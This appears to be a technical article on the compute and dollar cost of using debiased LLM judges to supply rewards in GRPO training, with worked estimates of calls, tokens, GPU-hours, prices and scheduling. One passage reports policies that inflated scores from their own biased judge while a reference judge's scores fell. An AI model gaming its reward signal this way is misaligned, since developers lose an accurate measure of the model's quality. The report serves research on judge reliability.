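# The compute cost of debiased AI judges in reinforcement learning, and how to reduce it

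## How a debiased judge supplies rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, an external scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by checking the result against a known solution or running the code on tests. No such program exists for open-ended tasks like drafting a letter of condolence or explaining the terms of a lease, so developers often use a second large language model (LLM), called a judge, to score the answers.

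An AI judge is far cheaper than a human grader, but it is biased. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of ways to produce rewards, lists preferences for the judge's own text and for answers in a particular position among the inherent weaknesses of AI-generated rewards. Debiasing is any procedure that weakens such preferences. The usual procedures require extra computation because they put the same question to a judge several times or let the judge write at length before it answers.

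### One training step

The model in training is the policy. A widely used algorithm for updating it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes G complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. They differ from one another because the policy picks its words with some randomness. A judge or another reward model then gives every rollout a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards r₁ to r_G into advantages:

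Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. A rollout with a positive advantage scored above its group's average, and the update makes every token (word or piece of a word) in it more likely in that context. A negative advantage makes the tokens less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single update. The new policy then generates the rollouts for the next batch.

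In a hypothetical group of four rollouts that a judge scores from 0 to 9, the fair scores are 4, 6, 7 and 7, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.22. Rollout B repeats itself at length, and a judge biased toward long answers gives it 8 instead of the fair score of 6.

| Rollout | Fair score | Advantage | Score from the length-biased judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.63 | 4 | −1.67 |
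| B (padded) | 6 | 0.00 | 8 | +1.00 |
| C | 7 | +0.82 | 7 | +0.33 |
| D | 7 | +0.82 | 7 | +0.33 |

With fair scores, the update reinforces C and D, the two better answers, and neither reinforces nor discourages B. With biased scores, it reinforces B the most and reinforces C and D less than half as strongly as before, even though their scores have not changed.

A bias that shifts every score in a group equally doesn't change the advantages. If the judge gave all four rollouts one point too many, the group average would also rise by one point. Errors that differ between rollouts do change the advantages, and even small ones can have a large effect because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow where rewards barely vary. With scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7, the last rollout gets an advantage of +1.73,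 about twice what a 7 earned in the table. If the judge gave that extra point by mistake, the algorithm magnifies the mistake.

### Pointwise, pairwise, scalar and reasoning judges

A pointwise judge reads one answer and scores it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges of this kind to train policies with GRPO, with groups of eight rollouts and whole-number scores from 0 to 9. For the reward, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, instead of using the single score the judge wrote. For example, if the judge assigns 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4. This separates rollouts that would otherwise tie.

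A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. GRPO requires a numerical reward for each rollout, so these verdicts must be converted into numbers. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues compared each rollout with all the others in its group and used its share of wins as its reward, so a rollout that beat two of the three others got 0.67. Another option is to compare each rollout with a stored answer, called an anchor response.

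Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off between the two formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A pointwise judge may miss subtle differences between two answers, and its absolute scores may drift if the judge model changes. A pairwise judge compares the answers directly, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

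Both formats usually rely on a model that writes its verdict as text. A scalar reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. *RRC* (2026) describes a linear layer that converts the model's final internal representation of the prompt and answer into that score. Scoring an answer this way takes about as much compute as generating a single token, according to *RLBFF* (2025). A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. It can be pointwise or pairwise, and Liu and colleagues trained both kinds, along with non-reasoning versions for comparison.

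### The biases

Position bias is the tendency of a pairwise judge to favour the answer in a certain slot, usually the first. A pointwise judge cannot have this bias because it sees only one answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, asked ChatGPT to compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of the same pairs, but on only 5% of pairs that compared Vicuna with a clearly weaker model. Position therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality, as they often will be in training, because the rollouts in a group come from one policy.

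Whether current judges still show this bias depends on how they are tested. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls it negligible in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but each test pair consisted of two identical answers. Such pairs are easy to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that the judges of 2023 correctly declared identical answers a tie but still made mistakes when answers were merely similar. On 1,120 pairs of different answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the verdict changed with the order in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for the small Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B. Some of those reversals may be random rather than the result of a preference for one position.

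The distinction matters in practice because a biased judge can look like one that can't tell good responses from bad ones. *OSCAR* (2026) considers a hypothetical judge whose sensitivity to quality is 1 and whose position effect is equally large. A statistical model that omits position estimates the sensitivity at 0.528.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers fifteen judges and finds the bias strong in cheap ones and absent in frontier ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants a cheap judge for a long training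 run. But price does not reliably predict the bias. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he classes as a frontier model, favoured longer answers nearly as much as Llama 3.3-70B, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

To measure style bias, a judge's preference for how an answer is presented, Soumik paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bold type, bullet points). He subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no preference. Four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Style bias was the largest bias in his study. Human readers might also prefer markdown because it is easier to read, so he had two people judge 30 of the pairs. In this small sample, they chose markdown 57% of the time on average, well below the 73% to 97% for those four judges.

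Judges may also favor text from certain models, often themselves or related models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth. This bias is serious on a leaderboard but should matter less inside a GRPO group, because all the rollouts come from the same policy and a bonus for that policy's family would cancel when the group's average reward is subtracted. The bias returns if rollouts are compared with another model's stored answer, or if some rollouts resemble the judge's own writing more than others do.

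### Three costly remedies

Order swapping targets position bias. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. In the version that became standard for evaluation, set out by Zheng and colleagues, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore produce only ties, so its bias would favour neither answer. Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar method a few weeks earlier, in which the judge scores both answers in both orders and each answer's two scores are averaged. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), by Li, Jiang and colleagues, credits order swapping to Zheng's group and notes that developers have since used it widely when producing reward signals for training. Swapping doubles the number of judge calls. Zheng and colleagues also mention assigning the order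 at random, which needs no extra calls and lets the errors even out over many comparisons.

*JudgeLM* (2023) calls swapping a compromise that takes twice the time and leaves the judge as unreliable as before, and proposes training the judge on examples in both orders instead. Swapping works against position bias because the experimenter can change the order without changing either answer. It doesn't correct for biases about length or formatting, which stay the same in both orders, so a judge that prefers bullet points will favor them both times.

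A panel of judges is meant to reduce the biases peculiar to any single judge, especially a preference for text from its own model family. Verga and colleagues had three models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) score each answer separately, then pooled the results by vote or by average. A panel of three makes three times as many calls as a single judge. Theirs still brought a saving because its small models replaced one large one, but a developer who adds members to a judge already in use multiplies the calls without that saving. Pooling can remove only the errors that members don't share, and Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that they share many. For example, a panel made up of the four judges that favored markdown in Soumik's study would presumably favor it too.

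Long reasoning is meant to reduce grading mistakes, such as accepting a wrong answer because it looks plausible. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could misgrade elementary math problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In 20 trials on ten such problems, the default judge passed a wrong answer 14 times. When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to 6. Wang and colleagues give another reason to put the analysis before the score, which is that a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the score cannot have informed it. Reasoning doesn't multiply compute by a fixed factor, because the increase depends on how much the judge writes.

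### From one benchmark to every rollout

These remedies were developed for evaluation, which requires little judging. MT-bench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions with two turns each, so a pointwise judge gives each model 160 scores. Doubling that to 320 adds little compute, and the results stay valid for as long as people cite them.

Liu and colleagues had about 117,000 prompts for training their policies. With eight rollouts per prompt, a single pass needs some 936,000 rewards, nearly six thousand times the MT-bench figure. This count assumes a pointwise judge with no debiasing beyond its reasoning. Little of the judging can be reused, because the policy changes at every step and generates new answers. The judging also can't be left until the end of the run, because the algorithm needs a group's rewards to compute its advantages. Liu and colleagues note that a reasoning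 judge can take at least as much computation as the policy it grades, and they hosted theirs on separate machines.

A biased judge misranks some models when used for a benchmark, and when used for training it moves the policy towards whatever it overrates. Liu and colleagues observed this in training with judges that did not reason. Most of the policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that served as the reference, rose for a time and then fell. However, combining remedies for bias multiplies the number of judge calls. A panel of three that judges each pair in both orders makes six calls where a single judge with a fixed order makes one, and this increase applies to every comparison at every step of a training run.

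## Calculating the judging cost of one rollout

The judging cost of a rollout is the number of judge calls it needs multiplied by the cost per call. A developer can estimate both before training starts, using the settings of the run and a small sample of judgements to measure how much the judge writes. The estimate can be in tokens, arithmetic operations, hours on a graphics processor (GPU) or dollars. The same debiasing scheme can look sixteen times as expensive as plain judging in one unit and nearly forty times in another.

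### Counting the calls

Four settings and the group size G determine the number of calls:

calls per rollout = (comparisons per group × orders × judges × repeated votes) / G

A comparison is one pair of rollouts or, with a pointwise judge, one rollout. "Orders" is 2 if the judge sees each pair in both orders and 1 otherwise. "Judges" is the number of judges on the panel. "Repeated votes" is the number of times each judge answers exactly the same question. Some developers set this above 1 because a judge that picks its words with some randomness can reach different verdicts on different tries.

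A group of eight rollouts contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If the judge compares every pair in both orders, it makes 56 calls. That is 7 calls per rollout, because each rollout appears in 14 calls and shares each one with another rollout.

| Scheme for a group of eight | Comparisons | Orders | Judges | Votes | Calls per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
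| All pairs, both orders | 28 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The same with a panel of three | 28 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| The same with three votes from each judge | 28 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 63 |

Comparing all pairs in both orders takes G − 1 calls per rollout. A group of 16 would therefore need 15 calls per rollout and 240 in total, compared with 56 in total for a group of eight. Schemes that compare only some of the pairs lower the first factor without changing the others.

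*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the judging compute for a whole run by multiplying the number of training iterations by the prompts per iteration, the rollouts per prompt and the compute per score. A run of 500 iterations with 250 prompts each and eight rollouts per prompt produces a million rollouts. At 7 calls per rollout, that is 7 million judge calls, or 21 million with a panel of three. When the judge compares all pairs, the compute per score rises with the group size.

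### Counting the tokens

Suppose each rollout is 700 tokens long, and the user's prompt and the judge's instructions are 300 tokens each. In a pairwise call, the judge then reads 300 + 300 + (2 × 700) = 2,000 tokens. Suppose it also writes 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, before it names the winner.

The figure of 1,000 tokens is realistic, though not an upper limit. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues compares RM-R1, a judge that reasons in writing, with CAMEL, which returned each verdict in a single token. RM-R1 generated about 900 tokens per verdict on one benchmark and about 1,100 on another. In another comparison in the survey, the reasoning judges generated thousands of tokens per task.

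Over seven calls per rollout, the judge reads 14,000 tokens and writes 7,000, ten times the 700 tokens the policy wrote to produce the rollout. If the policy's answers grew to 1,400 tokens during the run, the judge would read 3,400 tokens per call instead of 2,000, and the developer's original estimate would be too low.

The baseline is one pointwise call without reasoning. Its input is 1,300 tokens (the prompt, the instructions and a single answer), and its output is one token, the score.

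### From tokens to operations

A common rule of thumb is that processing one token takes 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The rule applies both to tokens the model reads and to tokens it writes. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a small model that suggests ideas with the larger model that writes the answers. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text but is a small share of the total at the lengths in this example.

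For training, the multiplier is 6. The update runs the rollout through the model once (2N per token), then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute (4N per token).

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 5.1 billion are active. That model is a plausible judge for a policy of 8 billion parameters. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used this pairing, with the judge on a separate GPU.

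For the running example, the operations per rollout are:

- Judge: 2 × 5.1 billion × 21,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴
- Policy, generating the rollout: 2 × 8 billion × 700 tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³
- Policy, learning from it: 6 × 8 billion × 700 tokens ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³

The policy's total for generation and the update is about 4.5 × 10¹³. The judge does nearly five times as much arithmetic, even though it has fewer active parameters.

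This count slightly understates the policy's compute because it leaves out the prompt tokens. The omission hardly matters for generation, since all eight rollouts can share the work of reading one prompt. Labiad and colleagues leave prompts out of part of their estimate for the same reason. In the update, a 300-token prompt could add up to 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per rollout. Some GRPO runs also pass each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model to keep the policy close to it, which adds another 1.1 × 10¹³ operations. With both additions, the judge still does about three times as much arithmetic as the policy.

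The baseline call, plain pointwise scoring, takes only 1.3 × 10¹³ operations, less than a third of the policy's total. Comparing all pairs in both orders with reasoning takes sixteen times as many. Both counts rise in proportion to the judge's size. Labiad and colleagues graded with a 32.5-billion-parameter model that activates all its parameters for every token. With that judge, the full scheme would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per rollout, about thirty times the policy's total.

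### Why written tokens take longer, and the conversion to GPU-hours

Writing a token takes the same number of operations as reading one but much more time. All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so the GPU can load the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to the whole prompt in parallel. Each token the model writes depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to load the active parameters again for every token, and it spends most of its time waiting for them to load.

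According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can perform 989 trillion operations per second and load 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. It must therefore perform about 295 operations per byte loaded to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it runs a model that stores each parameter in two bytes and writes one answer at a time, it performs about one operation per byte.

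The example judge takes about thirty times as long to write its verdict as to read its prompt, even though the prompt has twice as many tokens. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format of 4.25 bits per parameter, and the parameter counts in its model card imply that the GPU loads about 5 billion bytes for each token the judge writes. That limits an H100 to about 670 tokens per second for a single request, so a verdict of 1,000 tokens takes at least 1.5 seconds. Reading the 2,000-token prompt takes about 0.05 seconds if the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed.

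Batching narrows the gap, because a GPU that processes many requests at once can load each parameter once and use it for all of them. The 56 calls for one group can be batched together, and a training step contains many groups. A mixture-of-experts model gains less from a small batch than a dense model does, because different requests use different experts, so the GPU must load more of the 116.8 billion parameters.

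The conversion from operations to GPU-hours is:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* sets a training target of more than 40%. At exactly 40%, judging a million rollouts in the running example takes about 150 H100-hours, while the policy's own generation and updates take about 31. Assuming 40% is optimistic for a judge that writes a lot. At the other extreme, if the GPU handled one request at a time, the same judging would take about 3,000 H100-hours, nearly all of it spent writing.

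A real system takes somewhere between 150 and 3,000 GPU-hours, and a developer can find out where it falls only by running a timed trial on the actual hardware, because an operation count isn't enough. The baseline, a million pointwise calls without reasoning, is much easier to predict. It consists almost entirely of reading input, so 40% utilization is a fair assumption, which gives about 9 GPU-hours.

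### How much a cache can reuse

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token and stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored numbers instead of computing them again. Each token's numbers depend on everything before it, so exact reuse stops at the first token that differs.

This limits the saving from order swapping. Suppose the judge's prompt contains the instructions, the user's prompt, the first answer and the second answer, in that order. After a swap, only the instructions and the user's prompt stay in place, so the server can reuse 600 of the 2,000 tokens, or 30%, and must process both answers again. If the developer puts the instructions at the end, the server can reuse only 300 tokens.

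Across the whole group the cache does better. Each of the eight rollouts comes first in seven of the 56 calls, and those seven calls share their first 1,300 tokens. The server then has to read:

- the instructions and the user's prompt once: 600 tokens
- each rollout once in first position: 8 × 700 = 5,600 tokens
- a second answer in every call: 56 × 700 = 39,200 tokens

With the cache, the judge reads a total of 45,400 new tokens instead of 112,000, about 60% fewer. Per rollout, that is about 5,700 instead of 14,000, and the judge's operations fall from 2.1 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁴. The cache doesn't reduce the computation for the 7,000 tokens the judge writes, and writing them takes most of the time.

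A second answer order, a second judge and a second vote each double the number of calls, but with caching they add different amounts of compute. A second vote from the same judge can reuse the entire prompt, so it only adds the compute for generating the output. A second order can reuse the beginning of the prompt. A second judge from another company can't reuse anything, because only the model that computed the cached values can use them.

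Engineers have tried to get around the prefix rule by adjusting the stored numbers when a passage moves to a new position, or by recomputing only some of them. These approximations are risky for judges. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that approximate methods that work well for generating answers can change a judge's decision about which answer is best. This is a particular problem for order swapping, because the developer can't tell verdicts flipped by the approximation from those flipped by position bias.

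### The price through an API

A developer who rents a judge from its maker pays by the token, and written tokens cost more than read ones. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5, which sits in the middle of the range, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. For one rollout in the running example:

- Reading: 14,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.028
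- Writing: 7,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.070

Judging one rollout costs $0.098 in total, or about $98,000 for a million rollouts. Output tokens make up a third of the tokens and 71% of the cost. The 936,000 rewards counted earlier for a single pass through one research group's prompts would cost about $92,000 under this scheme.

The table compares the steps from the baseline to the full scheme. Every row assumes a group of eight, no caching, and the same size and price for each judge. The operations and price columns describe different judges. The operations are for a judge with 5.1 billion active parameters, and the prices are for Sonnet 5.5, whose size Anthropic has not published.

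| Scheme | Tokens read per rollout | Tokens written per rollout | Operations per rollout | Price per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no reasoning (baseline) | 1,300 | 1 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | $0.0026 |
| Pointwise with reasoning | 1,300 | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | $0.013 |
| All pairs, one order, no reasoning | 7,000 | 3.5 | 7.1 × 10¹³ | $0.014 |
| All pairs, both orders, no reasoning | 14,000 | 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | $0.028 |
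| All pairs, both orders, with reasoning | 14,000 | 7,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | $0.098 |
| The same with a panel of three | 42,000 | 21,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | $0.29 |

One judge with the full scheme costs about 38 times as much as the baseline but uses only 16 times as many operations, because written tokens are priced at five times the rate of read ones. The largest increase comes from comparing all pairs of answers instead of scoring answers one at a time, which multiplies the price by 5.4 before any debiasing and also introduces position bias. Judging each pair in both orders then doubles the price, reasoning multiplies it by 3.5, and the panel triples it.

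Caching is one of two discounts that can reduce this cost. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal reading price for text that Sonnet 5.5 retrieves from a cache, and 25% more than the normal price to store it there for five minutes. With the best possible reuse inside each group, reading would cost about $0.013 per rollout instead of $0.028, and the total would fall from $0.098 to $0.083. This assumes that Anthropic will cache passages this short and that the model finishes reading the first call with a given opening before the others arrive. If all 56 calls are sent at once, there is nothing in the cache for them to retrieve.

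The other discount halves the price of input and output tokens for requests that don't need an immediate response, which would bring the uncached example down to $0.049. It suits a developer who is collecting verdicts in advance to train a cheaper reward model, but it works poorly for live training because every step would have to wait for its verdicts.

The choice of judge affects the cost more than either discount does. At list prices, the full scheme costs $0.39 per rollout with Claude Fable 5.2, $0.20 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.005 with Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the current models. Haiku could compare all pairs in both orders, with reasoning, for about twice the price of a single pointwise score from Sonnet. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which biases Haiku has, since judging each pair in both orders corrects only for position bias.

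## Measuring and scheduling the judge in a real training run

The GPU-hour estimates so far count only the time GPUs spend computing. In a real run, the policy's GPUs may sit idle while the judge runs, and the judge's GPUs while the policy generates text or is being trained. The developer pays for those idle hours too, so the cost depends on scheduling as well as on the number of judge calls and tokens.

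### What published runs have paid

Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to judge search agents and timed their training with and without the judge. A search agent answers a question by looking things up over several rounds. The reward came from checking the final answer against a known one. The judge read each round and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the search had found something new and relevant, and another on whether the reasoning was sound. When the final answer was correct, the algorithm gave most of the credit to the rounds that passed both tests. Training lasted 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and four rollouts per question, or 25,600 rollouts in all.

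| | Without the judge | With the judge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| Hours | 8.8 | 11.7 | 33% |
| GPU-hours | 35.2 | 58.5 | 66% |

Wang and colleagues report only the 33% increase in running time and call the overhead manageable. The increase in GPU-hours is twice as large. The judge's own GPU accounts for about half of the extra GPU-hours (11.7 of 23.3). The other 11.6 come from the four training GPUs, which the run occupied for 2.9 hours longer. Some of that delay may come from longer rollouts rather than from running the judge, since a policy trained with the judge may search differently.

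This extra compute was for plain judging, with no order swapping and no panel. Judging raised the larger policy's score on a set of hard questions from 29.9% to 31.4%. The two runs had the same number of steps but used different amounts of compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether the run without a judge would have caught up with 66% more GPU-hours.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, trained agents that use software tools. One of their baselines asked GPT-4o-mini to score every action from 1 to 10, which took about half a second per call. Their runs needed at most 20,000 scores, or 2.8 hours. They estimate that a run with 32 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and 500 steps would need about 0.77 million scores, which they convert to 107 GPU-hours.

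At the same rate, the running example's 21 million calls with a panel of three would take about 2,900 hours. That falls between the two extremes calculated earlier, which for such a panel come to 450 and 9,000 GPU-hours. But the estimate rests on assumptions that pull in opposite directions:

- It treats each call as if it occupied a whole GPU for half a second. OpenAI's servers can process many requests at once, so the true GPU time per call is probably lower.
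- It assumes that every call is as quick as GPT-4o-mini's. The running example's judge needs at least 1.5 seconds if it handles one request at a time.

If the judge could answer 56 calls at once without slowing down, a developer would wait about 52 hours for judging instead of 2,900. The number of calls and the price per call would stay the same.

Kim and colleagues use the estimate to argue for their own reward, a small classifier that reads numbers the policy has already computed while writing. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds per action, about 2,500 times less than the judge call. The gap is that large because the classifier has almost nothing left to compute. By comparison, a survey of reward models reports that generative ones, which write out their verdicts, are about five times slower than scalar ones under relatively controlled conditions.

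A large number of calls doesn't always make judging the main expense. Labiad and colleagues needed 1,024 judge calls per problem before a single update. Their small policy wrote eight lists of ideas for solving a math problem, a larger model wrote 128 answers based on each list, and a judge checked every answer. A typical training step took about 413 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
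|---|---|---|
| Larger model writes the answers | 300 | 73% |
| Judge checks them | 85 | 21% |
| Policy writes the lists of ideas | 18 | 4% |
| Policy update | 10 | 2% |

Judging the answers took less than a third as long as writing them, even though the judge was called once for every answer. The judge only had to compare each final answer with the correct one and return a yes or no. A judge of open-ended answers can't rely on such a comparison, and 1,024 calls that each generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning would have taken much longer.

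### How many GPUs to give the judge

A developer who hosts the judge can put it on its own GPUs or let it share the policy's GPUs. Wang and colleagues gave the judge one of their five GPUs, and another run, discussed below, gave it half of its GPUs. Labiad and colleagues used the model that wrote the answers as the judge too. They explain that a separate judge of similar quality would have been about as large and would have taken GPUs away from an already slow training loop.

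Giving the judge too few GPUs can use more GPU-hours in total than giving it many, because the policy's GPUs sit idle while they wait for it. The running example needs about 31 GPU-hours for the policy and 150 for a single judge, at 40% utilization. Suppose the policy has four GPUs and its work can overlap completely with the judge's.

| Judge GPUs | Policy's work | Judge's work | Length of the run | GPU-hours paid for |
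|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 hours | 150 hours | 150 hours | 750 |
| 20 | 7.8 hours | 7.5 hours | 7.8 hours | 186 |

With one judge GPU, the policy's four GPUs are idle for about 95% of the run. Adding 19 more judge GPUs cuts the run's total GPU-hours by three quarters, even though the judge does the same amount of work. With more than 20, the policy becomes the bottleneck and any extra judge GPUs are idle part of the time.

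The best ratio of judge GPUs to policy GPUs differs from run to run. For plain pointwise scoring, the judge needs only 9 GPU-hours, so two GPUs could keep up with the policy's four. Sharing the GPUs avoids choosing a ratio, since the same machines can generate, judge and train in turn. But the GPUs then need enough memory for both models, or time to load one in place of the other.

### Judging before the last rollout is finished

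The simplest schedule sends rollouts to the judge only after the policy has finished the whole batch. Rollouts differ in length, so most finish well before the slowest one. A pointwise judge can score each rollout as soon as it ends, and a pairwise judge can start once two rollouts in a group are complete.

The judge can make most of its calls before the last rollout in a group finishes. In a group of eight, the first seven rollouts form 21 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 42 calls. Only the 14 calls that involve the last rollout have to wait for it. In a group of G rollouts, these calls make up 2/G of the total, which is a quarter for a group of eight and an eighth for a group of 16.

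When a rollout consists of many actions, the judge can start even sooner. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to operate desktop software, using a 9-billion-parameter judge that works in two stages. The judge first writes a short note on each action, based on screenshots. At the end, it reads the notes, looks again at any screenshots it needs, and scores the rollout. The notes don't depend on later actions, so the judge can write them while the software carries out the policy's next commands, when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

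Wan and colleagues ran the training twice in each of three kinds of software, once with all judging at the end and once with the notes written along the way. Early judging reduced the average overhead per round of interaction by 57%, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. Overhead here is all the time not spent on the policy's own computation or on the software, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge. The time saved over a run depends on the length of the whole round, which fell by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

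The benefit varied with the task. Overhead fell by two thirds in Chrome tasks, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds, but only from 10.2 to 6.2 seconds in operating-system tasks. The result will probably differ for a judge of written answers, which has no software to wait for and usually can't assess an answer well before reading the end.

Overlapping judging with answer writing also requires idle GPUs. In the experiment of Labiad and colleagues, overlapping all 85 seconds of judging would shorten the step by 21%. But their judge is the same model that writes the answers, so starting it early would take GPU time from the writing.

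The policy can also generate its next batch while the judge is still scoring the previous one. This keeps generation running even if every verdict arrives late. The drawback is that each update then uses rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy.

### Sharing the judge's GPUs between runs

Even a well-scheduled judge receives its work in bursts. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) recorded the reward requests in a run that trained a model to write GPU code. Each of the run's 50 steps produced 2,048 rollouts, which were scored by compiling and running the code. No requests arrived for about half of each step, because the policy was being updated or had only just begun generating rollouts. Requests then rose to a peak of more than 180 in ten seconds and fell as the longest rollouts finished. A system with enough machines for the peak would leave most of them idle the rest of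 the time.

Zhu and colleagues at Peking University and ByteDance built a shared service to use those machines better. The policy can't update until every reward in the batch has arrived, so only the request that would finish last is urgent. The others can wait in a queue as long as they finish before it does. The service uses previous batches to predict when requests will arrive and how long they will take, which works because neighbouring steps are similar. It then reserves just enough machines to finish on time and adds more if some requests run longer than expected. When several training runs share the service, it prioritizes batches by when it expects them to finish.

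The service reduced the number of GPUs needed by a factor of up to 3.79, and the number of CPUs by up to 2.16, with little delay to training. These best-case figures come from tasks with checkable answers rather than from AI judges. The bursts should look similar with a judge, since they depend on when rollouts finish, but the savings may differ. Each test of GPU code needed a GPU to itself for accurate timing, while a judge can process many requests together. A large judge also takes time to load onto a new GPU, which makes it harder to add and remove GPUs within a training step. Several runs can avoid this delay by sharing a judge that stays loaded, provided that their bursts come at different times.

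### Shorter waits and less work

These schedules shorten the run or reduce the number of idle GPUs, but they don't change the number of judge calls or the number of tokens the judge reads and writes.

| Change | Waiting time | GPU-hours paid for | Judge's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging during generation | Shorter | Fewer, because the run ends sooner | Unchanged |
| More GPUs for an overloaded judge | Shorter | Fewer, until the policy becomes the bottleneck | Unchanged |
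| Shared service | About the same | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Prompt caching | Shorter | Fewer | Same calls, less reading |
| Fewer calls or shorter reasoning | Shorter | Fewer | Less |

If a developer rents the judge through an API, none of the first three changes would reduce the $98,000 bill in the running example. The developer would save only on the policy's GPUs, which would spend less time waiting. With a self-hosted judge, good scheduling can bring GPU time down towards the 181 GPU-hours of actual computation, but no lower.

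### What to log

A developer can't tell from the length of a run whether it needs a better schedule or less judging. Five measurements, recorded at every training step, separate the two:

- **Judge calls**, broken down by answer order, judge and repeated vote. In the run that Zhu and colleagues studied, the computation per step grew as the policy improved, because more of its code compiled and had to be tested. A trial at the start of training would have underestimated the total.
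- **Tokens read and written.** The log should separate newly processed input from input that the server retrieved from its cache. Wan and colleagues checked their cost estimates this way and found that, within one case, the server had cached the whole of the preceding request each time. Token totals are also a good basis for comparing ranking methods, because they don't depend on the hardware.
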